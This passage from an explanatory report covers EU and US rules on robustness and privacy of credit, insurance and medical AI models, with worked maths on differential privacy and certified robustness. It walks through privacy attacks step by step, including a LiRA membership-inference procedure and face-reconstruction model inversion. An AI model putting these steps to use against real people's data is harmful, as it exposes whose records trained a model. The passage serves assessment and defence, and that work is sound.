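Supervisors receive the most detail. Under the CRR, a bank must document its rating systems and the rationale for their design. For a statistical model, the documentation must describe the theory and assumptions, the tests on data from samples and periods other than those used to build the model, and any circumstances in which the model doesn't work effectively. A bank that knew its model was easy to manipulate should arguably say so there. It would have less reason to mention that a model leaks private information,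 since such a model can still predict defaults well.

A bank also needs its supervisor's permission for a material change to a rating system. If adversarial retraining counted as a material change, the bank would have to explain it before using the new model. This is a stronger check than the AI Act's self-assessment, but it applies only to models that the bank uses to calculate capital, which many lenders don't have.

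Banks give the public a much more general account. Article 452 of the CRR requires banks that use their own credit-risk models to publish a description of the rating process, including the number of key models for each portfolio and the main differences between them. They must also explain how they keep the people who review models independent of those who develop them, and compare predicted defaults with actual ones, which shows whether their estimates have been accurate. The article doesn't require banks to publish the results of attacks or the reasons behind a training method, and they can usually leave out proprietary or confidential information.

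### What applicants learn

Rejected applicants have a stronger claim to an explanation than members of the public. The new Consumer Credit Directive (Directive (EU) 2023/2225) covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages, and member states have had to apply it since 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, the applicant can ask for human intervention. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment, covering the "logic and risks" of the processing.

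An applicant might argue that the word "risks" includes the risk that the model will later reveal the applicant's own data, if the lender adds the application to its training data. The word more likely covers only risks in the assessment, such as an unfair rejection, because the explanation is meant to help people understand and contest a decision. Neither reading would oblige the lender to explain why it accepted more leakage in return for robustness.

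The EU Court of Justice considered a similar right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer used the GDPR's right of access to ask how the assessment worked. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

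Explanations of this kind are useful to applicants, but they can weaken both robustness and privacy. If a bank tells applicants that another €3,000 in their account would have secured the loan, they learn how much to save, but a dishonest applicant could instead borrow that amount for a month to get approved. Knowing exactly how the result depends on each input also helps someone guess a former customer's income. A bank that tests its model without these explanations is therefore testing a system less exposed to these risks than the one it runs.

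The judgment offers a partial solution. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which balances the interests case by case. Other people's data could include former customers' records that a detailed explanation would help to expose. The Court also ruled out national laws that automatically refuse access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A bank can therefore ask the authority or court to decide how much detail about its model is safe to release.

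None of this helps former customers who aren't applying for anything, and who have to rely on the GDPR's general rights.

### Insurance

Insurance models raise the same conflict with more sensitive data. A life insurer might train a pricing model on applicants' medical histories. An applicant could manipulate the model by leaving out a diagnosis, and a leak could reveal that a former applicant had cancer.

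The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, issued its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* on 6 August 2025. It is addressed to national supervisors and explains how existing insurance law applies to AI. *Integrating AI Systems*, by the law firm William Fry, lists eight themes in the opinion, which closely follow the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and include documentation, data governance, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Funds Europe reports that the opinion adds no new legal requirements and excludes systems that the AI Act prohibits or classes as high-risk.

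The opinion therefore covers a car insurer's pricing model but not the life insurer's. The exclusion avoids overlap with the AI Act, but the Act's rules for listed uses don't apply until December 2027. Until then, supervisors have more specific guidance on AI that prices car insurance than on AI that prices life insurance, although DORA and Solvency II (the main EU law on insurers' finances and governance) apply to both.

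The opinion goes further on deliberate attacks than the capital rules or the lending guidelines. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), insurers should make their systems resilient to threats such as data poisoning (tampering with training data). The consultancy iason (2025) mentions adversarial threats more generally, along with monitoring and fallback plans. Burning Cost (2026), a blog for insurance pricing teams, reports that the opinion's documentation has nine fields. One is for performance, with satisfactory levels that the insurer defines in advance, and another is for model security, which covers adversarial resilience, data poisoning and fallback plans.

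All of these threats concern how a model behaves rather than what information it reveals. A car insurer that trains a model on drivers' location data could describe its defences against manipulation in the security field and its accuracy in the performance field without considering whether the model reveals where somebody used to drive. It would be better to ask about leakage explicitly. EIOPA (2025) could do this in the more detailed work it plans on particular AI systems, or in the further guidance it plans to give where appropriate.

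### How the United States compares

American bank regulators have supervised models as a distinct source of risk since 2011, when the Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

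SR 11-7 called on developers to show that a model was "robust and stable" and to examine how it behaved over a range of inputs. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, doesn't use the word "robust". It recommends testing whether a model performs as intended, comparing its output with real outcomes and monitoring it as conditions change. These checks, like those in the European capital rules, are suited to detecting accidental failures. The guidance doesn't mention adversarial inputs or privacy.

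The guidance omits privacy largely because it defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" from decisions based on a model's output. When an outsider infers a former customer's income, the harm falls mainly on the customer and does not result from a decision by the bank. The bank might eventually lose money through lawsuits or lost business, but a validator could follow the guidance carefully without considering this.

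SR 26-2 recommends something like the trade-off record. It says validators should assess and document a model's design, including key modelling choices, assumptions and qualitative judgments. The choice of adversarial training or differential privacy would surely qualify. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed. A good challenger would ask what a defence had made worse. When a bank buys a model, the vendor may withhold the code, data and methods, but the bank should still try to understand the design.

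However, the guidance isn't enforceable. Banks won't face supervisory criticism for ignoring it, but regulators can still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that act with some autonomy) but covers other AI models, such as the bank's credit-scoring model. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

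The agencies promised a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They apparently haven't issued it. On 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described it as planned. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which has entries up to 2 December, doesn't include it.

Supervisors have nonetheless begun to ask banks about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report relayed by the payments news site PYMNTS in *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In May the OCC warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyberattacks on banks, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

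On 4 November the OCC published a framework for its examiners, OCC (2026), which calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. The framework covers privacy, cybersecurity and testing separately. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that banks may revisit privacy when a model or its data changes, and may extend cybersecurity controls to the integrity of data and models. A bank that did both would probably recheck its model for leaks after adversarial training. But the framework creates no expectations for banks, and the OCC considers it more applicable to generative and agentic AI than to models like the credit-scoring one. Examiners therefore have more specific prompts about privacy for a bank's chatbot than for its credit-scoring model.

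In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that rejects an applicant to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. As in Europe, the reasons concern the decision, not the design of the model. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act requires financial institutions to protect the security and confidentiality of customer records. A regulator could apply it to a model that leaks those records, but it doesn't require the institution to tell customers what it gained by accepting the risk of a leak.

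## What mathematical guarantees can prove

The rules described so far mostly leave it to providers to show that their models are robust and private enough. A mathematical proof is the strongest evidence they can offer, because it covers every attack of a given kind, not just those that testers have tried. But it is evidence only for the exact statement it proves, which is often narrower than it sounds.

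### Training with a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy compares training the X-ray classifier on all the clinic's scans with training it on all but one patient's. Take any set A of models that either procedure could produce. Let P(A) be the probability that training with the patient's scan produces a model in A, and Q(A) the probability that training without it does. Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023), in *Augment then Smooth*, give the standard definition. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set A and every scan,

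P(A) ≤ e^ε × Q(A) + δ

and the same is true with P and Q swapped. If epsilon (ε) is 1 and delta (δ) is zero, one scan can make any outcome at most e times as likely, or about 2.7 times. Delta is a small allowance for rare events in which that limit fails.

The usual way to satisfy the definition is to change how the model learns from each batch of data:

1. The program picks a random batch, giving every scan the same small chance of selection.
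2. For each scan separately, it computes a gradient, which is the change to the model's parameters that would most quickly reduce the error on that scan.
3. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C.
4. It adds the gradients together, adds random noise in proportion to C, and divides by the batch size.
5. It adjusts the model by a small step in the resulting direction and starts again with a new batch.

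At the end, the developer calculates epsilon and delta from the amount of noise, the chance of selection and the number of steps.

If C is 1, an ordinary scan with a gradient of length 0.6 keeps its full influence, while an unusual scan with a gradient of length 8 loses seven eighths of it. The noise can hide any single scan's contribution, but not the combined effect of hundreds of scans that change the model in the same direction. The model therefore learns what pneumonia usually looks like and learns less from unusual cases. Wu and colleagues found that some inputs to privately trained models had very large gradients, which may make it easy to fool the models by altering those inputs. They think the shortening in step 3 is the likely cause.

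### What epsilon means for an attacker

The statement that epsilon is 3 is of little use to a hospital's lawyer. Cresswell calls guarantees in this form an infamous example of poor communication by researchers. However, the definition of differential privacy translates directly into a limit on membership inference, which is working out whether a person's data was used to train a model.

An attacker examines the model and decides whether a patient's scan was in the training data. Let A be the set of models for which the attacker would answer yes. P(A) is then the true-positive rate, the chance of a yes when the scan was there, and Q(A) is the false-positive rate, the chance of a yes when it wasn't. The definition becomes:

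true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Applying the swapped version to the answer no gives another limit:

true-positive rate ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − false-positive rate − δ)

The lower of the two is the ceiling. The table shows it assuming a negligible delta and an attacker who wrongly identifies only 1% of the people who weren't in the data as being in it. The last column shows how far the model could raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that someone attended the HIV clinic, starting from 10%.

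| Epsilon | Highest possible true-positive rate | A 10% suspicion can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 11% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 23% |
| 3 | 20% | 69% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

An assessor can use the row for epsilon 1. At epsilon 8, the upper bound on attack success is so high that the proof provides no assurance. Attacks on that model might still fail, but the developer would have to show this by testing.

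The ceiling applies to each scan separately, so it also protects patients with unusual scans, which an average success rate does not. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the guarantee holds whatever other information the attacker has. The developer therefore doesn't need to guess whether anyone has kept an old scan.

Proving a demanding threshold, such as the earlier 55% limit on an attacker's accuracy, can require a lot of noise. If guessing would be right half the time and delta is negligible, the attacker's highest possible accuracy is e^ε / (1 + e^ε). The provider would therefore need an epsilon of about 0.2 to prove the 55% limit. With an epsilon of 1, which requires less noise, it could prove only a 73% limit and would have to rely on attack tests for evidence that accuracy stays within 55%.

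### Checking a privacy claim

In March 2025 the US standards institute NIST published its final guidance on such claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226; Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The guidance isn't binding, but European assessors could use it too, because the mathematics is the same everywhere. NIST says the final version uses more precise language than the 2023 draft. NIST offers no general rule for balancing privacy against usefulness and expects organisations to decide case by case.

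In the draft, Near and Darais (2023) described an epsilon of 1 or less as a conservative choice that gives strong protection in most cases. Many organisations have used values between 1 and 20, but Near and Darais warned that values near the top of that range don't always protect people in practice.

An assessor also has to ask what epsilon applies to. Near and Darais call this the unit of privacy, and consider it in many ways more important than epsilon. Suppose the developer guarantees an epsilon of 1 for each scan, but one patient had five scans. Removing each scan multiplies the permitted change by e, so the guarantee for the patient is only an epsilon of 5, and the ceiling in the table rises from 2.7% to 99.3%. The developer could avoid this by limiting how many scans each patient contributes, or by treating all of a patient's scans as one record.

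Repeated training has a similar effect, because the epsilons of separate analyses of the same data add up. If a bank retrains its credit-scoring model every quarter with an epsilon of 1, a customer whose record it uses all year has a total epsilon of 4, and the ceiling is about 55%. More careful accounting may produce a lower figure, but a bank that reports only the latest quarter's epsilon overstates its customers' protection.

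Delta also needs checking, because a program that published one randomly chosen patient's scan in full could satisfy the definition if delta were at least one divided by the number of patients. Near and Darais consider a delta of 0.00001 reasonable in most cases when converting guarantees from other versions of differential privacy. But with 200,000 patients, that delta by itself would permit such a program. Near and Darais prefer versions that exclude such complete failures.

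Conversion creates another problem for assessors. In one of the draft's examples, a single guarantee can be written as either an epsilon of 1.45 with a delta of 0.01 or an epsilon of 4.39 with a delta of 10^−20. An assessor who compared only the epsilons would think the first was much stronger. With a 1% false-positive rate, the first pair gives a ceiling of about 5% and the second about 81%. Both ceilings are valid, so the assessor can rely on the lower one. Near and Darais recommend reporting the original parameters, which would let the assessor make this calculation.

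### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training makes known attacks harder, but it has no comparable proof, and new attacks have defeated many defences of this sort. Randomised smoothing provides a proof, and a provider can apply this method to almost any classifier.

The software makes many copies of an X-ray, adds different random noise to each, and runs them all through the classifier. The answer that comes up most often becomes the result. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far someone can alter the original image without changing that result. If there are two possible answers, the certified radius is

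R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where sigma (σ) is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability of the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. If sigma is 0.5 and the classifier finds pneumonia in 90% of noisy copies, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64.

The proof is based on the least robust classifier that would still find pneumonia in 90% of the noisy copies. Altering the image shifts all the copies towards that classifier's decision boundary. After a shift of 0.5, at least 61% of the copies are still classified as pneumonia. The share can fall to 50% only when the shift reaches 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

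The radius measures the size of the whole alteration, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. On the usual scale of 255 levels, a radius of 0.64 would let someone change a single pixel by about 163 levels or 1,000 pixels by about 5 levels each. If an attacker changed every pixel of a small greyscale X-ray (224 by 224 pixels) equally, the change to each would have to be less than one level.

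Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a provider must estimate it from samples and apply a confidence bound before reporting a radius. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies indicate pneumonia, the provider can certify a radius of about 0.56 with 99.9% confidence. If 90,000 of 100,000 do, the radius is about 0.63. An assessor should therefore ask for the number of copies and the confidence level along with the radius.

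Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 110 seconds per photograph on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images. Predicting from 100 copies without a certificate took 0.15 seconds. The noise also makes the classifier less accurate. The best smoothed classifier at a radius of 0.5 gave correct, certified answers on 49% of images, and the best at a radius of 3 did so on only 12%. A hospital couldn't use a classifier with results like these, though sorting images into ImageNet's 1,000 categories is harder than answering yes or no about pneumonia.

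The first proofs for smoothing used methods from differential privacy. They treated the image as the database and its pixels as the entries to protect, so that a small change to the image could not affect the result much. This guarantee does not cover the patients in the training data. If a provider describes its smoothed classifier as using differential privacy, an assessor should check which data the guarantee covers.

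### Formal verification

Formal verification analyses the arithmetic inside a model instead of sampling noisy copies of an input. ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. The assessor specifies a property, for example that the decision stays the same, and the range of inputs for which it must hold. Software then tries to prove that the property holds for the whole range.

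Suppose an applicant could raise their account balance from €2,000 to as much as €5,000 by borrowing money for a month. A simple credit-scoring model gives 4 points for each €1,000, and the applicant now scores 48. The score can't exceed 60, so if the bank requires 65, no balance in that range will get the loan approved. For a neural network, software can calculate ranges like this layer by layer.

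These ranges can become too wide. Suppose one part of the network adds as many as 10 points as the balance rises and another subtracts the same number. Together they have no effect, but software that tracks them separately must allow for any change between −10 and +10. Cohen and colleagues call such methods conservative because they may fail to certify a model that is robust. Exact methods either find a harmful alteration or prove that there isn't one, but as of 2019 nobody had made them work on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values.

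Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that conservative methods still often require a particular kind of training and a lot of memory. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares verification tools under equal conditions but leaves out randomised smoothing, so a provider has little neutral evidence for choosing between the two approaches.

Verification is probably more useful for the bank than for the developer of the X-ray classifier. A credit-scoring model often has only a few dozen inputs, and the bank can base the range on what applicants could realistically change. It's much harder to describe every realistic change to an X-ray as a range.

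### What the proofs leave out

A robustness certificate guarantees that an answer stays the same, not that it is correct. A classifier that always answered "no pneumonia" would have an unlimited certified radius. On the earlier test set, in which 900 of 1,000 patients don't have pneumonia, it would achieve 90% certified accuracy and miss all 100 pneumonia cases. Providers should therefore report certified accuracy on pneumonia cases separately from the overall figure.

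Cullen and colleagues add that a certificate doesn't reveal whether someone has already altered the image. If an attacker changes an X-ray by more than the radius before it reaches the classifier, the software may certify the wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may also be able to make a smoothed classifier refuse to answer. Their certificate doesn't prevent this, and a refusal would be a problem for a hospital that relied on the classifier.

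A certificate for one kind of change also doesn't necessarily cover another. Rotating an image slightly may leave it looking the same to a radiologist but change thousands of pixels. The hospital's new scanner creates the same problem. If it made every pixel of the small X-ray 5 levels brighter, the total change would be about 4.4, almost seven times the certified radius in the example. The classifier might well still classify the image correctly, but the proof wouldn't guarantee it. For changes in equipment, patients or interest rates, the provider still needs ordinary tests on realistic data.

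The privacy proof still holds with new scanners, because it depends only on how the developer trained the model. But it doesn't protect people from conclusions based on facts about a whole group. If the classifier reveals that a certain pattern in the lungs is common among people with HIV, an outsider could draw conclusions about anyone with that pattern. Removing one patient's scan from the training data would barely change what the classifier reveals about the group, so differential privacy allows it to be revealed. The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on anonymity make a similar exception.

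Both kinds of proof also assume that the software does what the mathematics describes. Near and Darais explain that computers store numbers with limited precision, so a small amount of noise can disappear when a program adds it to a very large number. They advise developers to use well-tested libraries rather than write their own code. A more ordinary mistake is to process the scans in a fixed order when the calculation of epsilon assumes random batches, so the reported epsilon may be wrong even though the theorem is correct. Guarantees about the model also don't protect against theft of the original scans.

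For these reasons, an assessor needs the code and training settings as well as the final number. Near and Darais hoped their guidelines would lead to a standard and then to certification, so that non-experts could rely on someone else's check. Cullen and colleagues worry that users will hear the word "guaranteed" and neglect other security measures.

A provider can publish epsilon without helping an attacker, because the proof already assumes that the attacker knows how the training works. Publishing certificates for individual images is riskier. Cullen and colleagues point out that an attacker can use them to work out where to search for a successful alteration, and they recommend sharing the certificates only with trusted users. A provider could still give hospitals the certified accuracy for a whole test set.

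### Proving both at once

A provider that wants to guarantee both robustness and privacy has to train on altered or noisy images while limiting each patient's influence. Suppose it trains on a scan and three altered copies. If the program shortens each of the four gradients to a length of at most 1, together they can still contribute up to 4. The provider must then add about four times as much noise or accept a weaker privacy guarantee.

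Wu and colleagues avoid this by averaging the four gradients before shortening the result to a length of 1. The patient's total influence is then no greater than with only one scan, so the copies don't weaken the privacy guarantee. This works for adversarial copies too, as long as the program makes each copy from one patient's scan and the current model. It would fail if a copy blended scans from two patients, because removing either patient would then affect both patients' contributions. Smoothing the finished classifier doesn't weaken the guarantee either, because it doesn't use the training data again.

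The copies increase computing time. Private training already needs a separate gradient for every scan, so adding three copies of a scan means computing four gradients instead of one. Adversarial copies take even longer, because the program has to search for each harmful alteration. Wu and colleagues found that copies with simple random noise worked about as well and that adding more of them hardly helped, and they recommend using only a few.

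They tested the method with an epsilon of 3 and a delta of 0.00001. These are their results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with smoothing noise of 0.25. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a radius of at least 0.25.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images, without smoothing | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 9.5% |
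| Private only | 89.7% | 3.3% |
| Private, with noisy copies | 87.6% | 41.8% |
| Private, with adversarial copies | 87.9% | 44.3% |

Private training alone gave almost no certified robustness, while the combined method gave far more and lost about two points of ordinary accuracy. The conflict between privacy and robustness therefore depends partly on the training method, and a provider can't simply assert that privacy made robustness impossible. The conflict also doesn't arise in every case. On images of handwritten digits, private training alone achieved a certified accuracy of 88.3%, compared with 83.6% for ordinary training.

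Still, the combined guarantee is modest. More than half of the photographs had no certificate for a correct answer, even at a small radius. In the earlier table, an epsilon of 3 allows a true-positive rate of up to 20%. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on noisy copies without privacy, so it doesn't show how much the privacy guarantee reduced robustness. Wu and colleagues also began with a model already trained on ImageNet, and the privacy guarantee covers only the later training. If the developer of the X-ray classifier began with a model trained on another hospital's scans, the guarantee wouldn't protect that hospital's patients.

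A bank could consider a much simpler model instead. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, proved that the information a decision tree holds about its training data is at most roughly the number of its final branches times the logarithm of the number of inputs. A tree with a tenth as many final branches therefore has a limit a tenth as high. This supports the view that simple models leak less, but unlike differential privacy, it doesn't give an assessor a limit on what the model can leak about each customer.

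Simple models can also be easy to manipulate. Hsu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an attacker can greatly increase the errors of a short list of if-then rules by changing a few yes-or-no inputs. If each rule checks only one input, changing one input per applicant is enough. One remedy is for a bank to keep several different models that are about equally accurate and switch when someone finds a way to manipulate the current one. But each model the bank discloses gives an attacker more information about the training data. A bank that wants to show an assessor its alternative models should therefore do so in confidence, and count all the models it releases when it assesses privacy.

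## What experiments show about the trade-off

The proofs a provider can realistically obtain often leave a wide gap between what they guarantee and what an attacker could do in practice. Researchers study this gap by attacking models and counting how often the attacks succeed. They have found that adversarial robustness and privacy often conflict, and that how badly depends on the training method, the attack, and sometimes who decides whether the attack worked.

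### Measuring both properties by attack

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when someone alters them within a stated limit. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) measured it in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* with AutoAttack, a widely used suite of four attacks. Three use the model's gradients to search for the most harmful change, and the fourth uses only the model's outputs. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so a provider can't choose weak ones, but it can still choose how large the changes may be.

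For privacy, the usual benchmark is the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, describe how it works. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a patient's scan was in the training data:

1. The attacker trains a large number of imitation models on similar scans, half of them with the patient's scan and half without it.
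2. For each imitation, the attacker records how confident the model is in the right answer for that scan. This gives two bell curves, one for models that trained on the scan and one for models that didn't.
3. The attacker runs the scan through the real classifier and works out which curve fits its confidence better, and by how much.
4. The attacker answers yes only if the ratio exceeds a threshold, which is set so that false alarms are rare.

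The result is the share of members the attacker finds at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Average accuracy is a poor substitute because it can hide patients whom an attacker identifies with certainty, as in the earlier example of 20,000 scans.

The two measures can rank attacks differently. On CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs from the previous section, Jebreel and Sánchez compared a reduced version of LiRA, which needs less computation, with a crude attack that uses one confidence threshold for every image. The crude attack scored higher on a standard average measure, 60% to 56%. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found 0.1% of the members, no better than guessing, while the reduced LiRA found 3.3% and the full version 10.3%.

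An attack can also test a claim about epsilon. If an attacker finds 10% of members while wrongly naming 0.1% of non-members, the first rate is 100 times the second, so epsilon must be at least about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, before any allowance for chance. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for auditing privacy, reports minimums for CIFAR-10 of 2.37 with the full version of LiRA and 1.11 with a version that needs less computation. A developer who ran only the second version would have reported a minimum less than half as high.

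A failed attack is weaker evidence of privacy than a proof. A proof of differential privacy sets an upper bound on what anyone can learn, while an attack gives only a lower bound, which a better attack may raise. Robust accuracy measured by attacks has the same weakness, because a better attack can only lower it.

### What adversarial training does to privacy

The classic experiment, in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019), tested six defences against altered images, three of which included a method for verifying robustness. All six made membership inference easier. The attacker's advantage, measured as twice the gain in accuracy over guessing, grew by up to 4.5 times on a set of faces, 2 times on pictures of clothing and 3.5 times on CIFAR-10.

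This happens because adversarial training teaches the model to give the same answer when a training image is altered, but this doesn't carry over well to new images. On CIFAR-10, one adversarially trained model correctly classified 96% of altered training images but only 47% of altered test images. An attacker can exploit this gap by altering an image and checking whether the model is still confident. If it is, the image was probably in the training data. Song and colleagues found that this attack usually worked better on robust models than one using the original image, so a provider who tests an adversarially trained classifier only with unaltered scans may underestimate the leak.

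Their CIFAR-10 results for the three defences without verification also show that some trade-offs are simply bad bargains:

| Training | Correct on ordinary test images | Correct on altered test images | Attacker's accuracy on membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0% | 57.4% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87.3% | 46.6% | 75.7% |
| Distributional variant | 90.1% | 25.9% | 67.2% |
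| Difference-based variant | 88.0% | 46.5% | 67.1% |

The difference-based variant penalises the model when its outputs for an image and the altered copy differ. It was practically as robust as standard adversarial training and leaked considerably less. It leaked as much as the distributional variant but was far more robust. A provider who wrote only that robustness had reduced privacy would therefore leave out whether another method could have achieved the same robustness with less leakage.

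Song and colleagues measured average accuracy, so the table doesn't show how many people an attacker could identify with near certainty. They also gave the attacker the best possible threshold, and half of the images in the test were members. The ordinary model fails the 55% limit from the earlier example, so it wasn't especially private to begin with. Still, the comparison between the models is fair enough because they all faced the same test.

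### What differential privacy does to robustness

Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, tested how training with differential privacy affects a model's robustness. They trained two small networks to read handwritten digits, with and without it, and attacked them in several ways. They concluded that private training generally makes a model easier to fool.

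Their most striking figures come from the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's predictions. It starts from an image the model misclassifies and changes it step by step towards the original, keeping it misclassified. With changes of size 1 (measured over the whole image, like the certified radius in the previous section), the attack made one ordinary network misclassify 19.1% of digits and a private version misclassify 95.3%.

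Cresswell mistakenly cites these two numbers as success rates for membership inference, but the original table gives them for altered digits. On Cresswell's reading, differential privacy would have made the training data far easier to expose, although it exists to prevent that.

The 95.3% isn't typical either. It comes from one of three models that Boenisch and colleagues chose to illustrate a particular failure. The outcome depended enormously on C, the limit to which private training shortens each record's gradient. These are results for the same network with the noise at twice the limit:

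| Training | Fooled by changes of size 1 | Fooled by changes of size 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1% | 83.2% |
| Private, C = 1 | 22.6% | 72.4% |
| Private, C = 5 | 95.3% | 99.7% |
| Private, C = 10 | 98.3% | 100% |

Epsilon depends on the ratio of the noise to the clipping limit C, the batches and the number of steps, but not on C itself. The three private models should therefore have the same privacy guarantee, yet one is about as robust as the ordinary model and the other two are far less robust. In the second network, with C at 1, small changes fooled the private version on 36.3% of digits and the ordinary version on 27.5%. An assessor who reads that differential privacy made a classifier fragile should still ask which clipping limits the provider tried.

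Boenisch and colleagues illustrated a failure called gradient masking. Many attacks follow a model's gradients to find a harmful change. In some of the private models, most gradients were zero and the rest were huge, so these attacks got stuck and the models looked robust. Earlier researchers had taken this as a sign that differential privacy could improve robustness. The Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients, easily broke the same models. A provider acting in good faith could also mistake gradient masking for robustness.

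Torp and colleagues cite later work by Zhang and Bu, who found that differentially private models can be adversarially robust. The combined training method in the previous section also suggests that private models need not be fragile.

### Reconstructing faces

Torp and colleagues studied a different leak. Their models recognise faces, with one category for each person, and the attacker uses model inversion to recover what a person looks like. The attacker has a full copy of the model and a separate program, trained on other people's faces, that generates realistic faces. To reconstruct person 212, for example, the attacker adjusts a generated face until the model classifies it as person 212 with high confidence. A second, independent network then classifies the reconstructions, and leakage is the share it assigns to the right person.

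Leakage was 88% for an undefended model trained on 530 celebrities. Developers have usually attributed such leaks to the model storing too much information about its training images. Torp and colleagues tested this by deleting almost 98% of the pixels from every image before training. Leakage was still 59%, compared with 63% for an undefended model of similar accuracy trained on whole images. Deleting nearly all of the data would look impressive in an impact assessment, but here it barely reduced leakage at similar accuracy.

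Their explanation starts with the two kinds of pattern a model can use to tell people apart. Some are visible and stable, such as the shape of a nose. Others are faint pixel patterns that predict the right answer, but people can't see them and a tiny alteration destroys them. A model that relies on visible patterns is harder to fool, but it also gives an attacker something worth reconstructing.

One experiment on this trade-off compared seven defences against model inversion. Three are general-purpose and aim to reduce the private information in the model, while the other four mainly obstruct the attacker's search. In the general-purpose group, less leakage came with less robustness. One of these defences, which retrains only the later layers of an existing model, cut leakage from 88% to 19%, but the model's accuracy fell from 90% to zero under very small alterations to its inputs.

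Torp and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts a model's leakage from its ordinary accuracy and its robust accuracy at three sizes of alteration. They used 18 models, all with either no defence or a general-purpose one. A straight-line version of the formula had an adjusted R-squared of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit, and a version better suited to percentages scored 0.95 on a comparable measure. Ordinary accuracy barely improved the predictions once the formula included robust accuracy.

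In the second version, a reduction in leakage of one percentage point was associated with a loss of 0.31 points of robust accuracy at the largest of the three sizes, 5.4 points at the middle size and 0.91 at the smallest. These are separate estimates and shouldn't be added together. The estimate for the middle size is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 58.3, which isn't surprising for a formula with five coefficients fitted to 18 models.

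On the usual scale of 255 levels, the largest alteration changes a pixel by about two thirds of a level, which is too little for an ordinary image file to store. At the standard test size of 8 levels, every model, defended or not, had a robust accuracy of about zero. The robustness lost to the defences therefore matters mainly against an attacker who can feed numbers straight into the model. But a provider who reported only the standard test would appear to have gained privacy without losing robustness, since its model would score about zero both with and without the defence.

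A correlation among 18 models doesn't show causation, so Torp and colleagues invented a training method that does the opposite of adversarial training. It alters a picture of one person until the model classifies it as someone else, then trains the model to give that wrong name. The model learns to rely on the invisible patterns. They trained ten models, using this method on a randomly chosen half, and leakage fell from 84% to 6.5%.

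Random assignment shows that the training method caused the drop. The experiment also strongly supports the proposed explanation, though the method could hinder reconstruction in some other way. The method has a drawback as a practical defence, because the main version kept 94% accuracy on unaltered inputs but fell to 12% when they were altered by a few thousandths of a level. A provider that used it for a high-risk system would find this hard to justify under Article 15.

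### Attacks that adapt to the defence

The four defences that obstruct the attacker's search didn't fit the formula. One of them, NegLS, disrupts the search by training the model to be overconfident. It cut leakage to 16% and kept most of the model's robustness to small changes, so it seemed to avoid the trade-off.

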